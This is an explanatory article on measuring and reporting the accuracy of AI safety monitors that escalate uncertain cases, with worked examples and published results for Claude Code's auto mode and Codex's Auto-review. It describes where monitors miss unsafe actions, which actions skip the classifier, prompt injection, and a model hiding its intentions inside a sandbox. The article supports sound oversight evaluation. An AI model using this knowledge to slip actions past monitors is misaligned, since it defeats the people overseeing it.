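# How to report the performance of safety monitors that abstain or escalate when uncertain

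## What a monitor that can decline to decide does

A safety monitor is a classifier or language model that checks user prompts, model replies, or an AI agent's planned actions, such as deleting a file, for harm. Companies run monitors alongside their models because models trained to refuse harmful requests still comply with some. The simplest monitor labels each case harmful or harmless, and the system blocks or allows it accordingly. Many monitors can also abstain, giving no verdict. The system then usually escalates the case to a stronger model or a person. A monitor that abstains on hard cases will tend to look accurate on the rest, so its accuracy means little unless readers also know how many cases it abstained on, and which ones.

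Machine-learning researchers call this classification with a reject option, or selective classification. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, define such a model as a function that maps each input either to a label or to a symbol for "no prediction". The word "reject" can mislead readers used to content moderation, because a rejected prompt here is one that the classifier has declined to judge, and it may well be harmless.

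The idea goes back to a 1957 paper on character recognition by C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation (reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, 1977). Chow's machine read numerals printed in magnetic ink on checks. Worn print and electrical noise made some characters ambiguous, so Chow let the machine reject a character instead of identifying it. Chow treated a misreading as worse than a rejection, and a rejection as worse than a correct reading. When all misreadings were equally bad, Chow judged a machine by its error rate at a given rejection rate, so the practice of reporting the two rates together began with the method.

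Monitors of this kind now run in widely used products. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one that checks the actions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on several paid plans run under this check by default from 14 August 2026, and in October the company announced the same default for most Claude apps. Findings by Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, reported in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), informed monitors that Google has deployed in Gemini. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a chain for monitoring the company's internal traffic that starts with low-compute probes, continues with model-based reviewers and ends with a human response.

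### What the monitor scores

Most monitors produce a score and compare it with a threshold to reach a verdict. Systems differ in what they score. Kramár and colleagues score only prompts, looking for requests for help with cyberattacks. Their monitor is an activation probe, a small classifier that reads internal states the monitored model already computes, so it adds very little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) scores the exchange, using a classifier that reads the reply together with the prompt and updates its judgment as the model writes. The prompt can show that a reply full of code words is suspicious even when the reply looks innocent by itself.

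Claude Code's monitor scores a proposed action using the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot persuade the monitor to approve an action. It also removes tool results, since a web page or file may contain hostile instructions.

Every rate that follows depends on whether the unit is a step or a whole sequence. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) studies monitors that score a text as it unfolds, after each token, reasoning step or reply. Its monitor raises an alarm at the first step where the safety score drops below a threshold, and the paper counts the whole sequence as one flagged case. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless steps, and errors at different steps are independent, it will wrongly flag about 9.5% of harmless 100-step sequences. Readers can't tell which of these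 rates a report gives unless it states the unit.

### From one score to three outcomes

Let *s* be the score, with higher values meaning that harm is more likely. Two thresholds, a lower one *t*₀ and an upper one *t*₁, divide the scale into three outcomes:

- allow the case if *s* ≤ *t*₀
- escalate it if *t*₀ < *s* < *t*₁
- block it if *s* ≥ *t*₁

Kramár and colleagues use this rule to decide when a probe should hand a prompt to a larger language model. With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.9, for example, the system allows a prompt that scores 0.05, escalates one that scores 0.5, and blocks one that scores 0.95. Raising the lower threshold sends fewer prompts to the larger model, but the system will then allow some harmful prompts it would have escalated. Lowering the upper threshold also reduces escalations, but the system will block more harmless prompts. If the two thresholds are equal, the sytem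 only allows or blocks, like an ordinary monitor with two verdicts.

The thresholds need not be equally far from a central cutoff. Kramár and colleagues also try a symmetric version, which escalates everything within a fixed distance of the cutoff, and judge it simple but suboptimal. Their scoring of errors shows why symmetry is a poor default, since it weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. In the textbook case, where every error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of *c*, Chow's rule puts the thresholds at *c* and 1 − *c* on the probability of harm. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that applying the rule requires knowing only which side of a threshold the probability falls on. With *c* at 0.2, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same verdict, so a score can work well here without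 being an accurate probability across its whole range.

Escalating only cases with middling scores catches just some of those a monitor is likely to get wrong. Hendrickx and colleagues separate ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. Ambiguity arises when harmful and harmless cases look alike to the model, or when the model is too simple to fit the boundary between them. Such cases can be expected to score near the middle. Novelty arises when a case resembles nothing in the training data, and its score may then be extreme and wrong. Missing novel cases is a serious gap for safety monitors, because Hendrickx and colleagues list inputs built to mislead the classifier among the sources of novelty. An attack that pushes the score below the middle band is allowed through without escalation. The usual remedy is a separate filter that compares each input with the training data before the classifier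 runs.

When a monitor abstains, the system must still do something with the case. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) studies a gate on AI agents' actions that can return "unknown", and suggests sending those cases to a reviewer, with the missing evidence spelled out, rather than blocking them silently. This choice affects how the cases should be reported as well as the user's experience. If the system blocks every unknown case and nobody looks at it again, those cases should be counted as blocked, because calling them escalated would overstate how much review takes place.

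### Two-sided bands and one-sided screens

The rule with two thresholds is a two-sided band, in which the monitor decides the clear cases at both ends and escalates those in the middle. Other systems use a one-sided screen, which has a single threshold. Everything below the threshold goes through, and everything above it goes to a further check, even when the harm is obvious, so the screen never blocks anything itself.

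Cunningham and colleagues built a screen of this kind. A light classifier reads every exchange and passes about 10% of traffic to a more accurate one that takes more compute. A flag from the light classifier leads to a second check rather than a refusal, so it can flag many harmless exchanges without annoying users. Claude Code similarly uses a fast filter that answers yes or no and is instructed to err toward blocking. Only the actions it flags go on to a slower check, in which the model reasons before it decides.

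A band escalates only the cases that are hardest for the monitor to tell apart, while a screen also escalates the most blatant attacks. A screen can therefore have a high escalation rate even when few cases are uncertain. A screen can only err by letting harm through, whereas a band can also block harmless cases.

A published false-positive rate may describe escalations rather than blocks. Anthropic reports a false-positive rate of 8.5% for Claude Code's fast filter, measured on 10,000 real actions by its own employees. The filter sends those actions to a slower check instead of blocking them, and the full system blocks 0.4% of harmless actions. In the terms used here, 8.5% is the filter's escalation rate on harmless actions, and 0.4% is the false-alarm rate of the two stages together.

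Claude Code also has an escalation rule that doesn't depend on any single score. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it falls back to manual approval by the user. A count of escalated cases would not include these handovers, so a report would need to list them separately.

### A worked example

The monitor in this example and all its counts are invented. It uses a two-sided band and scores 1,000,000 agent actions a day, of which 1,000 are harmful.

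| | Blocked | Allowed | Escalated | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 600 | 50 | 350 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 1,000 | 978,000 | 20,000 | 999,000 |
| Total | 1,600 | 978,050 | 20,350 | 1,000,000 |

The usual measures are all fractions of these counts, and most of the confusion about them comes from the denominators.

| Measure | Numerator | Denominator | In the example |
|---|---|---|---:|
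| Coverage | Cases the monitor blocks or allows itself | All scored cases | 97.97% |
| Escalation rate | Escalated cases | All scored cases | 2.035% |
| Selective risk | Harmful cases allowed plus harmless cases blocked | Cases the monitor decides itself | 0.107% |
| Generalized risk | Harmful cases allowed plus harmless cases blocked | All scored cases | 0.105% |
| Miss rate | Harmful cases allowed | All harmful scored cases | 5% |
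| False-alarm rate | Harmless cases blocked | All harmless scored cases | 0.10% |
| Monitored share | Cases that reach the monitor | All traffic | 100% (assumed) |

The four cells in which the monitor reached a verdict add up to 600 + 50 + 1,000 + 978,000 = 979,650 cases, so coverage is 97.97% of the million. The monitor was correct in 978,600 of these, an accuracy on decided cases of 99.89%. The other 1,050 verdicts were errors, so selective risk is 1,050 / 979,650, or 0.11%.

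In conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that return a set of candidate labels for each case, "coverage" instead means the probability that the set contains the true label. The sections below call this set coverage. Coverage and set coverage can move in opposite directions. A monitor that always answered "harmful or harmless" would have a set coverage of 100%, because one of the two labels is always right, but a coverage of zero, because it never decided between them.

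Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) distinguish the two kinds of risk in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. Selective risk is the probability that a verdict is wrong, given that the classifier issued one. Generalized risk is the probability that the classifier issues a verdict on an incoming case and that verdict is wrong, an outcome the paper calls a silent failure. Generalized risk therefore equals selective risk multiplied by coverage. In the example, the two are nearly equal because coverage is close to 100%. At 50% coverage, generalized risk would be half of selective risk.

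Both treat a missed harmful action and a blocked harmless one as the same kind of error, so the 50 misses here are hard to see among the 1,000 false alarms. The miss rate and the false-alarm rate report the two errors separately. Anthropic defines its false-negative and false-positive rates in the same way, as the fraction of dangerous actions let through and the fraction of benign ones blocked. If a monitor could only allow or block, a miss rate of 5% would imply that it blocked the other 95% of harmful actions. The invented monitor can also escalate, and it blocks 60% of harmful actions, allows 5% and leaves 35% for reviewers to judge. Depending on what the reviewers do with those 350 cases, the whole system stops anywhere from 60% to 95% of the harmful actions.

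Those reviewers receive 20,350 cases a day, of which 350 are harmful. Harmful actions are about 17 times as common in this queue as in the traffic as a whole, so the monitor has done useful sorting, but reviewers still look at about 57 harmless actions for each harmful one. The 99.89% accuracy does not measure this, and it almost entirely reflects harmless traffic because only 650 of the 979,650 decided cases are harmful.

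The monitored share cannot be calculated from the table, because the table includes only actions that reached the monitor. The example assumes that all actions did. If the same product ran another million actions a day that skipped the monitor, the monitored share would fall to 50% while every other figure stayed the same. Real systems let some actions skip it. In Claude Code, file reads, searches and edits inside the project directory skip the monitor, while shell commands, web requests and file operations outside the project go to it. Users can add rules that exempt more actions, and many had exempted whole programming-language interpreters, which let an agent run any code. Anthropic suspends those broad rules in auto mode because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the monitor.

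## How leaving out undecided cases distorts the reported accuracy

A monitor's recall is the share of harmful cases that it catches. If a hypothetical monitor blocked 600 harmful actions, allowed 50 and escalated 350, its recall depends on how the escalations are counted. Dropping them gives 600 / 650, or 92.3%. Counting them as caught gives 950 / 1,000, or 95%, and counting them as missed gives 600 / 1,000, or 60%. If a report doesn't state how it counted escalations, readers can't tell which kind of recall it gives.

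The choice also affects the false-alarm rate, because the monitor escalated 20,000 harmless actions as well.

| Escalated actions counted as | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Left out | 92.3% | 0.10% |
| Blocked | 95.0% | 2.10% |
| Allowed | 60.0% | 0.10% |
| Judged correctly (best case) | 95.0% | 0.10% |
| Judged wrongly (worst case) | 60.0% | 2.10% |

The best case assumes that reviewers judge every escalated action correctly, and the worst case assumes that they get every one wrong. Real reviewers fall somewhere between. A developer who quotes a recall of 95% next to a false-alarm rate of 0.10% has therefore assumed perfect reviewers, perhaps without noticing. Blocking everything the monitor escalates would also bring recall to 95%, but the system would block 21 times as many harmless actions as it would with perfect reviewers.

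Dropping the escalated cases amounts to assuming that the monitor would have been as accurate on them as on the cases it decided. That is unlikely, since it escalated them because their scores were unclear. Dropping them also lets a developer raise recall without the monitor blocking any more harmful actions. Suppose the developer widens the range of scores that trigger escalation, so that the monitor escalates 40 of the 50 harmful actions it used to allow. Recall on decided cases rises from 92.3% to 98.4%. Whether the change improves safety depends on how many of those 40 actions the reviewers block.

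### Coverage of harmful and harmless cases

Quoting overall coverage beside recall does not solve the problem, because harmless actions dominate overall coverage just as they dominate overall accuracy. The invented monitor has an overall coverage of 97.97%, but it decided only 650 of the 1,000 harmful actions, a coverage of 65%, against 98% of the harmless ones. If it escalated every harmful action, overall coverage would fall only to 97.90%.

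Overall coverage also depends on the mix of harmful and harmless actions. On a test set with equal numbers of each, the same monitor would have an overall coverage of about 81.5%, provided the actions of each kind resembled those in its normal traffic. Its coverage would still be 65% on harmful actions and 98% on harmless ones. A reader who sees only the overall figure drop from 98% to 81.5% cannot tell whether the monitor got worse or the test changed.

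Readers can also work out the bounds on recall from the coverage of harmful cases. Multiplying this coverage by the recall on decided cases gives the worst-case recall, here 65% × 92.3% = 60%. Adding the 35% of harmful cases that the monitor escalated gives the best case, 95%.

### Inconclusive results in medical tests

Medical researchers have faced the same problem for decades, because many diagnostic tests give results that are neither positive nor negative. *Diagnostic accuracy studies* (Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the problem with a CT scan for bladder cancer. Among 148 patients with cancer, the scan was positive for 130, negative for 8 and inconclusive for 10. Among 599 patients without cancer, it was positive for 1, negative for 497 and inconclusive for 101.

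Leaving out the 111 inconclusive results makes the scan look very accurate. Its sensitivity, the medical term for recall, is 94%, and 99% of patients with a positive result have cancer. Shinkins and colleagues argue for counting the inconclusive results as positive, because these patients would still need a further bladder examination. Sensitivity then rises only to 95%, but just 58% of the patients counted as positive have cancer, and the share of healthy patients who test negative drops from almost 100% to 83%. The undecided cases here were mostly healthy people, so leaving them out mainly hid false alarms, whereas leaving out the invented monitor's undecided cases mainly hides misses.

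Their rule is that the analysis should follow what happens to the patient. For monitors, this means that an escalated action counts as blocked while the system holds it for review, and as allowed if it runs in the meantime. Counting the invented monitor's escalated actions as blocked lowers the share of blocked actions that are harmful from 37.5% to 4.3%, much the same effect as in the bladder example.

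STARD, a set of reporting standards for studies of diagnostic tests, requires researchers to state how they handled indeterminate results. The EQUATOR Network's *15. Indeterminate results* explains that ignoring these results biases estimates of accuracy unless they occur at random. It also describes the best-case and worst-case calculations used above. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends the worst case, which it calls "intention to diagnose", as a conservative default because dropping ambiguous patients can leave only the easy cases at either extreme. For the CT scan, sensitivity is 88% in the worst case. Despite STARD's requirement, Shinkins and colleagues pooled 22 reviews covering 1,156 studies and found that only 35% of the studies had reported inconclusive results adequately.

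They also separate valid inconclusive results, which lie between positive and negative, from invalid ones, where the test failed or nobody recorded a result. Repeating a failed test may give a clear result, but repeating a borderline one will usually give another borderline result. Monitors can also fail, when they time out or the model behind them refuses to answer.

A test of Claude Code shows how a monitor's failures to answer can look like accurate detection. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, resubmitted recorded actions to the product's monitor after replacing the model behind it with a stronger one. The monitor then missed 1 of the 24 actions that went beyond what the user had authorized, down from 10. But the stronger model had refused to answer all 197 requests that reached the monitor's second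 stage, and Claude Code blocks an action when it receives no verdict. These refusals accounted for the entire drop in misses, while wrongly blocked actions rose from 23 to 134 out of 224.

### Whether an inconclusive finding is an error

Forensic scientists disagree more sharply, because their error rates can help to convict someone. A firearms examiner comparing two bullets can conclude that they came from the same gun or from different guns, or call the comparison inconclusive. In a large study by the FBI and the Ames Laboratory, 173 examiners made 8,640 comparisons of bullets and cartridge cases. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* gives an estimated false-positive rate of 0.656% for bullets, where a false positive means matching bullets that came from different guns.

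The examiners called 65% of those comparisons between samples from different guns inconclusive. *Inconclusives, errors, and error rates in forensic firearms analysis* (Dorfman and Valliant, 2022) recalculates the study's error rates for bullets under four conventions.

| Inconclusive findings counted as | Errors on bullets from different guns | Errors on bullets from the same gun |
|---|---:|---:|
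| Left out | 2.04% | 3.67% |
| Correct | 0.70% | 2.92% |
| Errors | 66.19% | 23.42% |
| "Different guns" | 0.70% | 23.42% |

The published error rate of 0.656% comes from a statistical model and is close to the raw rate of 0.70%, which counts every inconclusive finding as correct. The 95% confidence interval for the published rate extends up to 1.42%, but it is calculated on the same assumption, so 1.42% is not a limit on how high the true error rate might be.

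One reason to count an inconclusive finding as an error is that the bullets either did or did not come from the same gun, and the examiner failed to say which. This can deprive the prosecution or the defense of useful evidence. Some inconclusive findings also look avoidable. Dorfman and Valliant describe a study in which an algorithm decided every comparison with an error rate of 1.25%, while examiners called 28.2% of a subset inconclusive. The study covered a single type of mark from one gun model, so it is weak evidence about firearms work in general.

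Examiners may also answer differently in a study than in real cases. If they know that researchers are scoring them, they can avoid a recorded mistake by answering "inconclusive" on bullets similar to ones they might call a match in a real case. Even within the FBI study, examiners who saw the same pair of bullets again repeated their earlier conclusion only 79% of the time for bullets from the same gun and 65% for bullets from different guns.

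However, an examiner who reports "inconclusive" makes no claim about the gun, so the finding cannot be false in the way that a wrong match is. Some bullets carry too few marks to support any conclusion, and penalizing "inconclusive" would reward guessing. One option is to count an inconclusive finding as an error only when a panel of experts or the majority of examiners decides it was unjustified. Critics reply that this moves the problem to the panel's judgment.

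Leaving out inconclusive findings is hard to defend if they are more common for one kind of comparison, although *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies* (2025) attributes to Arkes and Koehler the view that one can leave them out. Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023) found such a difference in *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, with an inconclusive finding making it more likely that the cartridge cases came from different guns. Khan and Carriquiry (2023), in *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies*, accordingly treat "don't know" answers as missing data that an analysis has to account for.

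Dorfman and Valliant make a similar comparison with surveys, where a low response rate casts doubt on the result even though declining to answer is not a mistake. Monitors seem best understood in the same way. An escalation is not an error, since someone else will still judge the case, but a miss rate that ignores escalations is unreliable in the same way as a poll that most people declined to answer. Thresholds should be fixed before the test, because a developer who sets them after seeing the results can widen the range of scores that trigger escalation until it includes most of the misses.

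### Two approval rates for one reviewer

A related problem in published figures for coding agents is the choice of denominator. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. When Codex asks to go beyond those limits, a separate model called Auto-review can approve or deny the request in place of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates its use inside OpenAI with a snapshot of 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and were not reviewed. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

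OpenAI reports an approval rate of 99.1% for the actions sent to review and 99.93% for all actions. The higher figure counts every unreviewed action as an approval. Neither figure measures accuracy, because a reviewer that approved everything would score 100% on both.

The 99.1% does give some information about false alarms, because Trębacz and colleagues measured it against requests that users had approved. If the users were right to approve them, Auto-review wrongly denied about 0.9% of these requests. But user approval is a weak standard. Anthropic found that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts and took this as a sign that manual review can become habitual.

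The approval rate for reviewed actions also depends on which actions the sandbox allows without review. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation advises users to extend the sandbox to common safe tasks so that fewer requests need review. Suppose this removed 360 harmless requests from the 720 in the snapshot. Auto-review would then approve 353 of 360, or 98.1%, while the approval rate for all actions would stay at 99.93%. A reader who saw only the 98.1% figure might conclude that Auto-review had become stricter, though it would have judged every remaining request as before.

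Harmful cases are too rare in OpenAI's internal traffic to measure recall, so the company tested Auto-review on synthetic ones. Auto-review denied 90.3% of actions in which an overeager agent would have leaked data, weakened security or done something irreversible. For prompt injection, where hostile text in a file or web page tries to redirect the agent, the headline recall is 99.3%, but this covers just three categories of attack. According to a footnote, recall drops to 90.2% when the others, such as destructive deletion and data tampering, are included. Trębacz and colleagues explain that Auto-review allowed most of the missed cases because it rated them as not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. This may be a good reason to leave those categories out, but doing so raises the reported recall by nine points.

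These recall figures apply only to requests that reach Auto-review. If half of all harmful actions took place inside the sandbox, a reviewer with 90.3% recall would stop about 45% of the total. The sandbox limits the damage such actions can do, but Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could act there without its actions reaching Auto-review.

### Actions that never reach the monitor

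*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), a stress test of Claude Code's auto mode, shows how large this gap can be. The researchers gave the agent 128 requests that left the limits of its authority unclear, and judged 253 actions that changed something. They counted an action as unsafe if it affected anything the user had not authorized. Of the 253 actions, 93 were edits inside the project directory, which the classifier does not check.

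| | Blocked | Allowed by the classifier | Never classified | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unsafe | 27 | 64 | 51 | 142 |
| Safe | 22 | 47 | 42 | 111 |
| Total | 49 | 111 | 93 | 253 |

Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 unsafe actions, a miss rate of 81.0%. Only 91 of those actions reached the classifier, which let through 64, a miss rate of 70.3%. The other 51 went through without reaching the classifier, so the classifier's miss rate alone overstates the protection that users got.

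The classifier checked 63% of all actions in this test and 64% of the unsafe ones. Its recall on the unsafe actions it checked was 29.7%, so auto mode stopped 19% of all unsafe actions (29.7% × 64%). Even a perfect classifier would have missed the 36% of unsafe actions that never reached it. Counting unchecked actions also lowers the false-alarm rate, from 31.9% of the safe actions checked to 19.8% of all safe actions, because auto mode cannot block an action it does not check.

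These numbers do not describe ordinary use, because Ji and colleagues chose requests where authorized and unauthorized targets were easy to confuse. They caution against comparing their results with Anthropic's own miss rate of 17%. They tested only one agent model, and the 95% confidence interval for the 81.0% figure runs from 73.8% to 87.4%. The gap persisted after the version of Claude Code they tested in April 2026. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) used a later version and notes that file operations already allowed inside the working directory still skip the classifier.

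Yang and colleagues ran newer versions of three coding agents on the same benchmark. Claude Code's monitor missed 13 of the 24 unsafe actions submitted to it, or 54%. Because this rate excludes actions that were never submitted to the monitor, it should be compared with the earlier 70.3%. Comparing it with the 81.0% would make the improvement look much larger than it was. The sample of 24 actions is also too small to measure the improvement well.

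In the same test, Codex's reviewer approved 78 of 84 unsafe actions, a recall of 7%, compared with the 90.3% that OpenAI measured on its synthetic cases. The model behind the reviewer had changed between the two measurements, but much of the difference probably comes from how each test defined harm. Yang and colleagues found that 132 of the 143 unsafe actions across the three products broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. When they added the rules to the requests, Codex's miss rate fell from 92% to between 20% and 26%. Anyone reporting a miss rate therefore also needs to state how the testers decided what was harmful and whether the monitor could have known.

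### The counts to publish

At a minimum, a developer should publish a table with two rows, for harmful and harmless cases, and three columns, for blocked, allowed and escalated cases. Shinkins and colleagues recommend the same six cells for medical tests, so that readers who disagree with how a study treated inconclusive results can recalculate its accuracy. For the invented monitor, readers can use the table to work out all three values of recall, the bounds on the false-alarm rate, and coverage for each kind of case. The cells should hold counts, because readers can't tell from a percentage alone whether it is based on 24 cases or 24,000. The developer should also state whether an escalated action waits for the reviewer or runs in the meantime.

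Time-outs and refusals belong in a separate count, even if the system blocks the actions involved. According to OpenAI, Codex already keeps them separate and tells the agent that a time-out alone does not mean an action is unsafe. Actions that skip the monitor also need their own count, split into harmful and harmless where a test makes this possible.

Sometimes the people who label the cases cannot tell whether an action was harmful. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* describes a nine-cell version of the medical table that adds a category for patients whose true condition remains unclear. A monitor's table could likewise include a third row for actions that the labelers could not classify. Many actions that broke unstated rules in the coding-agent tests might belong there, since a monitor given only the user's request would have had no evidence that they were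 forbidden.

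## Plotting error against coverage and choosing a threshold

A table of counts describes a monitor at one pair of thresholds. Developers who have not yet chosen thresholds, or who want to compare two monitors that escalate different shares of traffic, need to know how a monitor's errors change as it escalates more. The usual tool is the risk-coverage curve, which plots selective risk against coverage.

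### Building the curve from ten cases

Drawing the curve requires a confidence score for each verdict. For a monitor that outputs a probability of harm, this is usually the probability it gives to its own verdict, so harm scores of 0.02 and 0.98 both mean a confidence of 0.98. The table below shows an invented monitor, A, on ten labelled cases, sorted from most to least confident. In the first row, the monitor decides only its most confident case and escalates the other nine. In each later row, it decides one more.

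| Cases decided | Coverage | Confidence in the case added | Verdict on it | Errors so far | Selective risk | Generalized risk |
|---:|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10% | 0.99 | Wrong | 1 | 100% | 10% |
| 2 | 20% | 0.97 | Right | 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 3 | 30% | 0.95 | Right | 1 | 33.3% | 10% |
| 4 | 40% | 0.93 | Right | 1 | 25% | 10% |
| 5 | 50% | 0.90 | Right | 1 | 20% | 10% |
| 6 | 60% | 0.86 | Right | 1 | 16.7% | 10% |
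| 7 | 70% | 0.81 | Right | 1 | 14.3% | 10% |
| 8 | 80% | 0.74 | Right | 1 | 12.5% | 10% |
| 9 | 90% | 0.65 | Wrong | 2 | 22.2% | 20% |
| 10 | 100% | 0.56 | Wrong | 3 | 30% | 30% |

The curve plots selective risk against coverage. At its right-hand end, the monitor decides every case, so selective risk equals the ordinary error rate of 30%. Moving left means escalating more cases. Escalating the two least confident cases cuts selective risk to 12.5%, because the monitor got both wrong. Escalating more cases after that raises selective risk, because it removes only correct verdicts and leaves the confident error. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the curve would on average be flat at 30%.

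A developer can read the curve in either direction. If reviewers can take half of the cases, monitor A's selective risk is 20%. If selective risk must stay below 15%, the monitor can decide at most 80% of cases.

*CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) gives a result of the second kind for three guard models, published classifiers that developers can use as monitors. The guards' accuracy averaged between 58% and 69% over 13 safety datasets. The researchers trained or prompted separate models to predict whether each verdict was right, always testing on a dataset left out of training. They then kept only the verdicts rated most likely to be right. At an error rate of 15% on the kept verdicts, they could keep between 37.5% and 52.0% of all verdicts, depending on the guard.

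### The area under the curve

Researchers who compare many methods often reduce the curve to one number, the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), where lower is better. For ten cases, the AURC is the average of the ten selective risks, which is 0.324 for monitor A.

The confident error at the top of the list accounts for 90% of that area. A wrong verdict raises selective risk in its own row and in every row below it, by 1 divided by the number of cases decided in that row. The top error therefore adds (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10) / 10 = 0.293, while the errors in ninth and tenth place add only 0.021 and 0.010.

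Traub and colleagues proposed replacing AURC with the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC), which averages the generalized risks instead. Each error adds one tenth to the generalized risk in its own row and every later row. The three errors contribute 0.10, 0.02 and 0.01, for an AUGRC of 0.13. A confident error still counts for more than an unsure one, but the difference is smaller than under AURC. In a test of 1,000 cases, AURC weights an error on the most confident case about 11 times as heavily as one in the middle of the list, while AUGRC weights it twice as heavily.

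This difference can reverse a comparison. Suppose monitor B judges the same ten cases and gets four wrong, the ones it ranks fourth, sixth, seventh and eighth by confidence.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Errors in ten cases | 3 | 4 |
| Chance that a right verdict has higher confidence than a wrong one | 66.7% | 62.5% |
| AURC | 0.324 | 0.256 |
| Excess AURC | 0.259 | 0.143 |
| AUGRC | 0.13 | 0.19 |

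Monitor B makes more errors than monitor A and is worse at sorting them to the bottom of its list, yet its AURC is better. Excess AURC is a monitor's AURC minus the AURC it would have if it made the same number of errors but sorted them perfectly. It was designed to isolate the quality of the sorting, but B scores better on it too.

A confident error is the worst kind a monitor can make because no reviewer will see it, which is some reason to use AURC here. But A's confident error gets most of its weight in AURC from the rows where the monitor decides 10% to 30% of cases, and few developers would run a monitor that sends most of its traffic to reviewers. In every row where the monitors decide 60% of cases or more, B makes more errors than A.

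Traub and colleagues set out five requirements for a metric that covers all thresholds:

- It should reflect both how many errors the classifier makes and how well its confidence sorts them.
- It should improve whenever one of these improves and the other stays the same.
- Its measure of sorting should have a plain meaning, namely how far the order is from the ideal one.
- It should work with any confidence score, including scores that are not probabilities.
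- It should work with any measure of error.

AURC and excess AURC fail the second and third requirements. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, also depends on how accurate the probabilities are and can't be computed for other kinds of score. AUGRC meets all five. On large test sets it follows a simple formula, where *a* is the accuracy at full coverage and *q* is the chance that a right verdict has higher confidence than a wrong one:

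AUGRC = (1 − *q*) · *a*(1 − *a*) + ½(1 − *a*)²

With perfect sorting the first term disappears. With confidence scores that carry no information, AUGRC is half the error rate.

Traub and colleagues tested whether the choice of metric matters in practice by ranking 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, using 500 resampled versions of each test set. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of the six datasets. Changed rankings alone do not show which metric is right, but one case resembles monitors A and B. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, AURC ranked a method with lower accuracy and worse sorting above a better one. The better method made 446 errors, and four confident ones pushed up its curve. The photographs behind such errors were ambiguous or mislabeled. Labels for harm are at least as open to dispute, so one mislabeled case near the top of the list could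 decide which of two monitors looks better.

AURC also depends on the size of the test set. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024) shows that, with unlimited data, each error would have a weight of −ln(1 − *G*), where *G* is the share of cases in which the classifier is no more confident than it is in the misclassified case. The weight is 0.69 for an error at median confidence and 4.6 for one at the 99th percentile, and it has no upper limit. The weights average 1, so a classifier with uninformative confidence has an AURC equal to its error rate.

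In a test of *n* cases, the standard estimate replaces this weight with a sum of fractions, as in the calculation for monitor A. Zhou and colleagues prove that the estimated weights are biased in small samples, but that the estimate of AURC converges on the true value with an error that shrinks in proportion to √(ln *n* / *n*). At that rate, halving the error of a 1,000-case test takes about 5,000 cases. In experiments on images and product reviews, with samples of 8 to 1,024 cases, the estimate approached the value for the full test set as the samples grew. Zhou and colleagues leave imbalanced datasets to future work, so their results give little evidence about tests with only a handful of harmful cases.

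Neither area is the main result to report for a monitor already in use. Traub and colleagues propose AUGRC for comparing methods and consider selective risk at a fixed threshold suitable for describing a particular system. A monitor that escalates 2% of its traffic operates at the far right of the curve, but both areas average over the whole curve.

### Curves for rare harm

When harm is rare, the standard curve is nearly flat even for a useful monitor. The hypothetical monitor from the first section scores a million actions a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, and has a selective risk of 0.107%. Allowing every action unchecked would give a slightly lower error rate of 0.100%.

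The table below adds three invented settings for that monitor, with narrower and wider bands. The third row is the original one.

| Escalation rate | Harmful allowed | Harmless blocked | Accuracy on decided cases | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 300 | 1,500 | 99.82% | 30% | 0.15% |
| 0.5% | 150 | 1,200 | 99.86% | 15% | 0.12% |
| 2.035% | 50 | 1,000 | 99.89% | 5% | 0.10% |
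| 10% | 10 | 900 | 99.90% | 1% | 0.09% |

Between the first row and the last, accuracy rises by only 0.08 percentage points, too little to see on most charts, while the miss rate falls from 30% to 1%. A developer should plot the miss rate and the false-alarm rate as separate curves against the escalation rate. The curves show that raising escalation from 0.5% to 2% removes 100 misses a day, and that raising it further to 10% removes only 40 more while adding almost 80,000 reviews.

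Separate curves also allow for asymmetric bands. The standard curve sorts cases by confidence, which treats a harm score of 0.02 like one of 0.98, so it describes only bands centered on 0.5. Because different pairs of thresholds can give the same escalation rate, the report should state how the developer chose the pair for each point.

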